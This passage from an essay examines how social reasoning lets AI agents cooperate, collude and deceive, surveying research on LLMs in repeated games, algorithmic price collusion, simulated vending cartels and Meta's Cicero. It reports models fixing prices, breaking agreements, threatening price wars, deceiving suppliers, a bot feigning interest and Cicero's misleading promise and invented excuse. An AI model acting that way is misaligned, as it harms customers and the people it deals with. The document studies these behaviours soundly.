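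It is less clear which part of theory of mind helps children lie. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times over about eight months, starting when they were nearly four. The children's understanding of false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed. Three other abilities predicted it better: self-control, understanding that people want different things, and understanding that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. All three would help a child in the hiding game, so the result is compatible with the general argument, but it casts doubt on whether false-belief understanding is the main skill involved.

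Some players may even succeed without predicting anything. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, describes a study in which 6 of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception game, but only 2 of those 6 could say where their opponent would look. A player can win such a game by following a rule like "point to the wrong place". But the review also includes a study in which theory-of-mind training made autistic children and adolescents better at deception, as it did for the three-year-olds.

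The games measure willingness as well as ability. In three studies reported in *The Permission Paradox* (2026), researchers gave 279 Singaporean children aged three to six explicit permission to deceive. They expected this to increase deception, but it reduced it (Hedrih, 2026, *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*). How children understand the situation evidently affects whether they lie, and the training in the 2015 experiment may have changed that understanding too. Because the children in that experiment were randomly assigned, the training probably caused the lying, but the results can't show whether it gave them a new ability to lie or made them more willing to do so.

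### Did social intelligence evolve for competition or cooperation?

In 1988, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularised the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates became clever largely because it helped them outmanoeuvre rivals in their own group. If people had acquired theory of mind mainly to outwit each other, its harmful uses might seem to be the normal ones. Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed the main alternative in 2007 and named it after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They agreed that competition had shaped much of primate intelligence, but thought that the distinctive features of human thinking came from cooperation, including shared goals, communication and teaching.

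Evidence from people and simulations fits both accounts. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) notes that humans are better at theory of mind and more cooperative than other primates, and that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. But she also cites research on school bullies in which the ringleaders understood other minds better than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. In a simulated negotiation game, agents that could reason one level deeper than others ("I think that you think that I think") scored higher, up to five levels.

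The bullying result may not hold at every age. Monks (2000) found no superior theory of mind among young bullies, in contrast to older bullies. Findings on cheating and lying are also mixed. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes one experiment in which preschoolers with better theory of mind cheated less at a guessing game, and a larger body of work in which such children lied more often and more skilfully.

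The two hypotheses may also be less opposed than they look. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperation within them. A tribe that cooperates well is more likely to defeat its neighbours, and its members need to understand both their allies and their enemies. In any case, the reason an ability evolved doesn't limit what people can use it for. The three-year-olds used what they learned about pencil boxes to keep more sweets, although that wasn't why they were taught it. Either evolutionary history is even less relevant to a language model, which learned from text by people who were helping, flattering and cheating one another.

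### When better cooperation does harm

Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, proposed cooperation as a field of AI research. They define cooperation as finding ways to improve the joint welfare of those taking part, and the skills they want to build include understanding others, communicating and making commitments. Their list of the dangers is more interesting because they had good reason to present these skills favourably.

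Cooperation benefits its participants by definition, but it can harm people outside the group. Bidders who cooperate can rig an auction, and criminals find it easier to do business when they can check each other's reputations online. Competition often serves people outside the group better, which is why societies forbid firms to fix prices and students to share answers in an exam. An agent that is good at reaching agreements could therefore do harm without deceiving anyone it deals with.

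A second danger is that the same skills can be used for coercion. Someone who understands what another person needs can offer it or threaten to take it away. Someone who can commit to a course of action can make believable promises, but also believable threats. Communication skills can also be used to help or harm when interests partly conflict. Agents then have to learn to send messages that others will take as honest and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones, and both skills are useful to a deceiver.

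Some cooperation depends on coercion, so removing coercion altogether wouldn't solve the problem. A contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it, and punishment often keeps groups cooperating when individuals could gain by cheating. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that cooperation and coercion will be hard to separate in training too. If rivalry between groups is a good way to teach agents to cooperate, it may also teach them to compete and coerce.

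Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless think that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. Their main reason is that gains in coercion partly cancel out, much as two chess players who both train harder end up about evenly matched, while gains in cooperation add up. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't settle when it holds.

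The chess comparison depends on both players getting the training. A phone company can test its sales messages on thousands of customers, while each customer chooses a plan every few years and gets little practice at resisting them. Dafoe and colleagues add that even destructive abilities, such as nuclear weapons, can cancel out through deterrence. But deterrence requires that each side can hurt the other, and the customer has no comparable threat to make. Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis is most convincing for agents with similar skills and resources, and much less so for a company's agent dealing with an unassisted person.

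### The same inference in an assistant

The shopper's problem arises in milder forms whenever an assistant adapts to its user. Street, a researcher at Google, examines what theory of mind might do for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Her paper describes the possible benefits and risks of each use but does not measure how often they occur.

The most obvious benefit of theory of mind is that it helps an assistant work out what people want, which they rarely say exactly. A user who asks for help with a tax return may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and an assistant can help her better if it can infer which. A wrong inference can cause harm if the assistant also acts on it. Street imagines an assistant that takes a user's complaints about her boss as a wish to resign, and sends the resignation email. More accurate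 theory of mind would prevent this kind of harm, so the risk does not always increase as the skill improves.

Other harms do grow with social skill. An assistant that can infer what a user knows and believes can leave out facts that would bore her, but it can also leave out facts that would change her mind, and she would have trouble noticing either omission. Street cites evidence that language models already give less accurate answers to users who appear less knowledgeable. An assistant that recognises distress can respond with sympathy, which could be valuable in education or the care of elderly people, but may also lead lonely users to reveal too much or depend on the assistant too heavily. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) likewise lists invasion of privacy among the risks.

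Street adds that the result can be bad even if U isn't selfish. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward pleasing the user now over serving her later. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. Similarly, if the shopper already likes the premium plan, an assistant that aims to please her might agree that she will use it heavily, even with no commission at stake and nobody intending to cheat her.

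Two users can also have opposing interests. An agent that reads people well might get its user a better price at the other party's expense, and Street worries that unequal access to such agents would deepen existing inequalities. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) raises the same concern after finding that GPT-4 outperformed the average person on its questions about what one character thinks another believes. Those results should be read with some caution because the paper also found that the order of "true" and "false" in a question could affect the answers.

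### Isn't every capability dual-use?

A sceptic could accept all of this and find it trivial. Accountants and embezzlers both use arithmetic, and a translator can translate a love letter or a fraudster's email. If every capability serves good and bad ends, calling social skill dual-use doesn't distinguish it from other capabilities or give a reason to restrict it.

The objection is right about the label, but social skill contributes more to its harmful uses than arithmetic does, and those uses are harder to tell apart from the helpful ones. Arithmetic is a small part of embezzlement, which mostly consists of getting access to the money and hiding that it's gone. The commission seller's deception consists mostly of predicting what the shopper will believe and do. Once he has made that prediction, he differs from the honest adviser only in which message he prefers to send.

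The harm also comes through the victim's own decision. The shopper buys the premium plan willingly and may even thank the seller. Her right to refuse normally protects her well against bad offers, but it doesn't here, because the seller chose his message by predicting when she wouldn't refuse. An observer who sees only a willing customer and an accurate prediction of her behaviour can't tell that anything is wrong without also knowing the true probability of heavy use.

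None of this makes social skill uniquely dangerous, and it is a poor argument for building assistants that don't understand people. Such an assistant would have given the shopper no useful advice when the truth was 70%, and she would have missed a 16-point gain. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion, a question discussed in a later section. Whether social skill in general helps or harms depends on who has it, what they want and whether the other side can check their claims.

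### Can social skill protect people from manipulation?

Understanding how deception works might also make people harder to deceive. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009), three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind speaker over a malicious one. When the experimenter told children that a speaker meant to deceive them, they could recognise the speaker's lie only from about age four, and they got better at it over the next two years. Children begin to understand false beliefs at around the same age. In *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022), teaching preschoolers to deceive made them more wary of misleading informants.

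An assistant with the same skill could work for the shopper and notice that the seller gains if she switches, or that he mentions only the months when she used her phone a lot. Such help is more useful than it may seem, because deceivers also harm people who receive honest advice. For example, if a third of shoppers have a 70% chance of being heavy users and the rest have a 10% chance, the average is 30%, which is what our shopper believes before anyone speaks to her.

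If every speaker is honest, shoppers who follow the advice get 76 a third of the time and 60 otherwise, or about 65 on average. If every speaker says "70%" regardless of the truth and the shoppers believe it, the average falls to 44. They would do better to ignore everyone and take the basic plan for 60. Dafoe and colleagues mention this option as a reason to think that unenforceable talk favours cooperation, since listeners can stop listening if it doesn't benefit them.

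A shopper who ignores the advice gives up some information when some of the speakers are honest. Take twelve shoppers, four with a 70% chance of heavy use and eight with a 10% chance, and suppose a quarter of speakers always say "70%" while the rest are honest. All four of the first group hear "70%", and so do two of the other eight. The average chance of heavy use among these six is (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.5, at which the plans are equally good. A shopper who can't tell the speakers apart should therefore follow the advice only if more than three quarters of them are honest.

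Now suppose that only half the speakers are honest, so she ought to ignore them all. If her assistant can identify more than two thirds of the dishonest ones without wrongly accusing anyone else, more than three quarters of the remaining speakers are honest, and their advice is worth following again. A good detector would help honest advisers as well as shoppers, a benefit of social skill that a focus on misuse can miss.

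This protection has limits. The assistant can work out that the seller has a motive to lie, but it needs the shopper's records to tell whether he is lying, because he says "70%" to heavy users too. Dafoe and colleagues' point about honest-seeming messages also implies that sellers can use the same skill to predict which claims a detector will flag, so any advantage for the defence may not last.

The assistant also speaks with an objective. To protect the shopper, it has to predict which warnings she will believe and what she will do about them, then decide which to give her. An assistant supplied by the phone company could expose every false claim by the company's rivals and stay silent about the company's own.

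## Do AI agents cooperate, and whom does their cooperation serve?

Suppose that Anna's assistant and Ben's arrange a meeting every week. Each can report its user's free hours honestly or lie that only the user's favourite hours are free. If both are honest, they settle on a decent hour, worth 3 to each user. If only one lies, its user gets a favourite hour, worth 5, and the other user gets 0. If both lie, they end up with a bad hour, worth 1 to each user. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which honesty counts as cooperating and lying as defecting. Whatever the other assistant does, lying gets the user a better result (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both users do worse if both assistants lie than if both are honest.

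Weekly meetings make retaliation possible. Suppose each assistant stays honest until the other lies, and then lies in every later week. Let δ be the weight it gives to next week's result compared with this week's. This is a number between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the assistant is impatient or the meetings might stop. Honesty every week is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A lie is worth 5 this week and 1 in every later week:

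5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A lie gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later week, so it brings no net gain if next week matters at least half as much as this one.

This condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two assistants that expect each other to lie will both lie, however much they care about the future. The condition also assumes that nobody knows which meeting will be the last. If both know that the tenth meeting is the last, neither has anything to lose by lying in it. Honesty in the ninth then can't earn any reward in the tenth, so neither has a reason to be honest in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

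### Language models in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 and four other early models play 1,224 ten-round games against each other. Each model's score was the percentage it earned of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85%. It scored highest (99%) in games where one outcome suits both players, and lowest (76%) in games where both do better by settling for their second choice.

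Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, which would put the condition at (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4 in a game without a known end. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the other nine. It earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating in every round, but the two players together got 100 points instead of 154.

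A selfish player should defect when the end is known, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 reasoned badly. But when Akata and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue, GPT-4 didn't adjust its play. A player who understood the condition would be more willing to cooperate when another round was likely. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

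GPT-4 lost points in a coordination game because it kept choosing its own favourite. In the game, two players choose between football and ballet, and each has a different favourite. If they choose the same one, the player whose favourite it is gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a program that took turns, it didn't adapt, so their choices matched only half the time. Yet it could predict the program's choices correctly from the fifth round on. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between predicting and acting in rock, paper, scissors. When the prompt made GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing, it began to take turns.

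Most research on cooperation between agents doesn't include people, but Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. The participants knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. Some played the ordinary version, and the others played the version that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own. The second group coordinated more often on football or ballet and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, that group and GPT-4 both cooperated slightly more often, but the participants' scores were no higher. Participants in the second group were also more likely to think that they had played a person. Ten rounds of two games are limited evidence about how people and models would work together, but the result suggests that changing a model's prompt can make it a better partner for people as well as for programs.

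### Sharing with a group

Cooperation becomes harder to sustain when more agents share something. Suppose five boats fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Each boat can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each tries to take 12, the lake is down to 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the boats empty it. Each boat has caught 32 tonnes by then, but would have caught 40 by the end of the fourth month if they had all kept to 10.

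*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) used a simulation called GovSim to put language models in three dilemmas of this kind. In each run, five copies of the same model acted as agents and could talk to each other. Only the largest models ever sustained the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Communication made a large difference to success. The agents may have failed because they didn't foresee the effects of their own harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to help with this by warning each agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. The models are more than two years old, so the survival rates are now mainly of historical interest.

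Two papers from 2025 found that reasoning can make language models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used a public goods game with groups of four. In a simple version, each player has 10 points and can put them in a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. If everyone contributes all their points, everyone ends up with 20. But each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so a player always ends up with more by keeping them. GPT-4o played a single round 100 times in each condition. It cooperated much less when it reasoned step by step, and less still as the number of steps grew. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise concluded that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

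A one-round game has no later rounds, so δ is zero and a selfish player does best by free-riding. Extra reasoning may simply have helped GPT-4o find that strategy. A user could even want this from an agent that deals with strangers only once. It becomes a problem if everyone's agent reasons this way, because each then finishes with 10 points instead of 20. It is also a problem if the agent does the same in repeated dealings, where *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* found that starting with defection can lead to worse results for the defector.

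*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested whether agents' cooperation carries over to unfamiliar partners. Twenty-five teams built agents for five settings in which players' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, playing games on a reality show, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. All the teams had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so they competed on the code around it. The teams couldn't see the final scenarios in advance. In some of these, copies of a team's agent were the majority, and in others a single copy had to fit in with a group that already had its own ways of doing things.

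The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, which cooperative agents need too. The absolute scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do, since Gemma 2 9B was small even in 2024. Several teams also said that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to those.

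The strike also shows why a high cooperation score isn't always good for everyone. Workers who strike together can win higher wages, while a worker who stays at work earns a wage and lets the others take the risk. The contest counts striking as cooperation, and the workers are cooperating with each other, but their boss pays for the higher wages.

### Two sellers and their customers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they would all gain from a common plan but fail to find one, like two friends who want to meet but go to different pubs. They are in conflict when their interests clash and they harm each other in pursuing them, as when fishing boats empty a shared lake. They collude when they cooperate in a way that harms someone else. A remedy for miscoordination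 and conflict can make collusion worse, because agents that can talk to each other are better at both preserving the lake's fish and fixing prices.

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them £5. They share 200 customers a day, who all go to the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge £8, each sells 100 lamps and makes £300. If one drops to £7.50, it sells all 200 and makes £500, while the other makes nothing. If they then compete until the price is £6, each makes £100. These profits, in hundreds of pounds, are the payoffs from Anna and Ben's game (3, 5, 0 and 1), so the same retaliation can keep the price at £8 as long as δ is at least 0.5.

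But the customers now pay £1,600 a day instead of £1,200, and the two shops gain exactly that extra £400 without anyone producing more. Pricing software can make such an arrangement easier to sustain, because a shop that undercuts its rival profits only until the rival responds. If the rival responds in minutes instead of a day, the next round comes so soon that its profits count almost as much as the current round's (a weight of almost 1).

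Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would keep prices high without any instruction to do so. Two agents based on GPT-4 each set a price for one firm over 300 rounds. They saw both prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave themselves notes for the next round. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that their competitor was a machine. In the basic version, with a cost of 1 per unit, firm 1's sales were

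q₁ = 100 · e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. If the firms played only once, each would charge 1.47 and make a profit of 22.29. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and make 33.75 from each. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the formula implies that the other earns most, about 41, by charging about 1.66. The condition for sustaining the monopoly price is therefore about (41 − 34)/(41 − 22), or a little under 0.4.

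Prices settled above the competitive level with both prompts Fish and colleagues tried. One prompt included repeated instructions not to undermine profitability, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The other included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume, and the average price was 1.69. A merchant could easily choose the first wording without thinking of collusion. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, so the behaviour persisted in the newer model.

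Plans to avoid a price war seem to be part of the reason. Fish and colleagues restarted old runs at an early round, deleted the agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The effects are small, but they show that the written plans influenced the prices and didn't just explain them afterward.

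The agents also punished each other, though much more gently than in the calculation above. With the first prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one firm predicted a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, or about 2 cents if the first cut lasted. When an agent with the first prompt faced one with the second, the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Since undercutting could be profitable, threats of retaliation can't fully explain the high prices. Instructions to value early profits more than later ones barely changed the price (1.685, against 1.689 without them). The instructions gave no number, so an agent could follow them and still have a δ above 0.4. But GPT-4 had also ignored the chance of another round in Akata and colleagues' games, so it is doubtful that it was weighing the future in this way at all.

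Competition law has trouble with prices that rise without an agreement. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it wouldn't. A seller who asked the same question in good faith could believe the answer and still overcharge customers. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned firms in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

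### Cartels between vending machines

More recent tests let agents make explicit agreements. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models by having them run businesses, puts several vending machines in one simulated location and has each model try to earn as much as it can in a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in which the models could email each other under pseudonyms.

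The business magazine Inc. Russia describes the first cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14, so customers were paying one cent a bottle less than the agreed minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the organisers to fine or disqualify Claude. The organisers accepted complaints but never acted on them.

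Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs, and it broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. The threat was both coercion and the retaliation that the condition relies on. Customers are better off when a cartel can't trust its members, even though the broken agreements might look like a failure of cooperation.

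Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to suggest fixing prices in an earlier round of the test. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that those three models played four games against each other in September 2026 without colluding, although all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to show that the newer models have lost the tendency to collude. Some of them might also have joined a cartel if another model had proposed one.

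An agent's reasons for refusing may also matter. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Opus 4.8 turning down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that refuses only because it expects a penalty might agree when it thinks nobody is checking. But a model's written reasons don't always determine its behaviour, which is why Fish and colleagues tested the reasons their models wrote by changing them.

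### From simulated markets to real ones

A simulation can show that a model is capable of something. GPT-5.2 can keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude or being able to talk to its competitor, so anyone who plans to use such an agent for pricing has reason to test for this. How often it would happen in a real shop depends on details that the experimenters chose. In Fish and colleagues' market, changing a few lines of the prompt made the difference between moderately high prices and nearly monopoly profits.

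The models in the vending test also knew they were in a simulation. They could behave worse than they would in a real business because cheating an imaginary customer harms nobody, or they could behave better because they suspect someone is grading them. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson still thinks the results deserve attention. He argues that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

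The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues used a formula to represent customers, and no new firm could enter to take advantage of the high prices, as one might in a real market. On the other hand, real agents may be able to communicate, which Fish and colleagues deliberately prevented. The concern about pricing algorithms doesn't come only from simulations. Hammond and colleagues include the German retail petrol market among their case studies of collusion, though that case involves older pricing software. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but this doesn't show that the tools collude.

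## What happens when AI agents negotiate?

High prices hurt customers most when they can't haggle. Bargaining gives buyers some influence over the price, and an agent can bargain for people who lack the time or confidence.

### The bargaining range

Suppose a seller will sell her piano for £600 or more, and a buyer will pay up to £900. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, so this gap is the bargaining range. At a price of p, the seller gains p − 600 and the buyer gains 900 − p. The two gains always add up to £300, so the price only affects how they split that total.

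An even split gives each of them £150, at a price of £750. The mathematician John Nash reached the same answer in his 1950 theory of bargaining, which picks the price that maximises the product of the two gains:

(p − 600)(900 − p)

The product is 22,500 at £750 and 20,000 at £800. Real bargainers often settle on a different price, because neither knows the other's limit and each has a reason to misstate their own.

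A reservation price depends on the alternatives. If the seller really had a rival offer of £850, she would refuse anything less, and the price would have to lie between £850 and £900. An invented offer has the same effect if the buyer believes it. Splitting the new range evenly puts the price at £875, which raises the seller's gain from £150 to £275 and cuts the buyer's to £25. The piano is worth no more to anyone than before, so the seller's extra £125 comes from the buyer.

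The lie can also prevent a deal. If the buyer's limit had been £800, he would have concluded that no price could suit them both and left. They would have lost a deal worth £200 between them. If the seller had been honest and they had split that evenly, she would have gained £100.

She therefore has to guess his limit before she decides whether to lie. Suppose it is £900 with probability q and £800 otherwise. On average, she gains 150q + 100(1 − q) if she is honest and 275q if she lies and can't take it back, so lying pays better when q is above 100/225, or about 0.44. At q = 0.5, lying raises her average gain from £125 to £137.50 but cuts the buyer's from £125 to £12.50. If she were good enough at reading people to know that his limit was £800, she could invent an offer of £750 instead and still make a deal.

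Many negotiations involve more than a price. If the buyer badly wants the piano by Friday and the seller doesn't mind when it goes, the buyer can pay a little more for quick delivery and both gain. Negotiation researchers call this integrative bargaining, and they call bargaining over a single price distributive. Integrative bargaining works best when both sides reveal what they care about, but a buyer who admits he needs the piano by Friday also tells the seller that she can demand more for delivering it by then.

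### Bots that learned to feign interest

An early negotiating bot learned to exploit this problem without being instructed to. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of players divided a few books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, but the players valued the items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

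The first version of the bot imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, and it gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then trained it to pursue points by having it practise against the first version and learn from its scores. They also had it plan ahead. Before sending a message, it generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and chose the candidate with the best average result.

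In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The bot first asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books, kept both hats and scored 10 points to the partner's 6. A partner who knew that the books were worthless to the bot might have insisted on getting one of the hats, which would have given the bot 5 points and the partner 8. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a bot that imitated them was unlikely to produce a deceptive message, but a search for the highest score could favour one.

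The tougher bot wasn't much of a success against people. It earned 8.0 points per completed deal, compared with the imitator's 6.2, but it completed only 57.2% of its negotiations, compared with 76.5%. With the failures included, it averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7. The average for its human partners fell from 5.8 to 4.2, so the harder bargaining hurt them without helping the bot. Many people preferred to take nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept rephrasing the same demand. The bot had practised on an imitator that put up with this treatment, and which agreed to a deal 94.4% of the time. (These figures cover the bot's whole style of bargaining, so they don't reveal how much the feigned interest contributed.)

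### Was Cicero honest?

Promises are harder to rely on in Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing obliges them to do what they said. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the game.

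Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would probably hurt Cicero's position. The planner made a new plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

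Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against people who didn't know that one of the players was an AI. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero managed this while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained part of the system on messages that appeared truthful and tied each message to the moves Cicero planned at the time. Honesty also had a strategic purpose. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* explains that strong players are honest more often than casual ones because dependable alliances allow more complex strategies.

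Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and came to the opposite conclusion in *AI Deception*. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise, so it can't have changed its mind. On another occasion, it explained a ten-minute technical failure by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

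Cicero's design helps explain how honest training could still produce misleading behaviour. Cicero could send a promise that matched its plan, then change the plan in the next round of planning. The filter that protected its position would also tend to block any warning to a player it was about to attack. Neither feature explains the promise to England, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, regardless of what its makers intended.

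Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero broke its word in 24 new games with human players who knew that an AI was taking part. Software compared what players promised with what they did. It flagged possible broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of those flagged were real, so these rates are rough, but they give no sign that Cicero was less reliable than the people it played.

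People still trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. They also lied more often to Cicero, in roughly 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to each other. When Cicero suggested a move they hadn't planned, they adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person.

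Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games. It seems to have won mainly through its moves, because talking made little difference when Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other. The most useful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero is therefore good evidence that an agent can mislead people despite its designers' efforts to make it honest, but weak evidence that this helps it win.

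### Is it better to be warm or tough?

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested a much wider range of bargaining styles. They held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions. Each agent faced every other in three scenarios, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one, a buyer and seller negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues.

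GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. Warm agents reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation. When there were several issues, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides together. But among completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents earned more from completed deals, although the two sides created less value together.

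Comparing only completed deals can make warm agents seem to give too much away. Suppose an easy-going buyer will pay £800 for the piano, while a stubborn buyer won't go above £620. A cold seller annoys the stubborn buyer and sells only to the easy-going one, making £200 over her £600 limit. A warm seller with two pianos sells to both buyers and makes £220 in total. Her average is only £110 per deal, even though she did just as well with the first buyer and better with the second. Warm agents in the competition may have looked weaker per deal partly because they also reached agreements with difficult opponents, and the analysis doesn't adjust for this.

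The people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways, so the competition can't prove that warmth itself caused the extra deals. But the overall winner shows that an agent can claim a large share without leaving a bad impression. Its instructions made it prepare before negotiating by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away price and considering what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value exploited technical weaknesses in its opponents, and they rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

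The satisfied opponents were also language models, so their ratings matter only if people would feel the same. Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between ratings by people and by agents. The agents also had no later dealings in which a bad impression could hurt them. Warmth might help more in repeated negotiations, where the other side can retaliate or go elsewhere.

### When one side has the stronger agent

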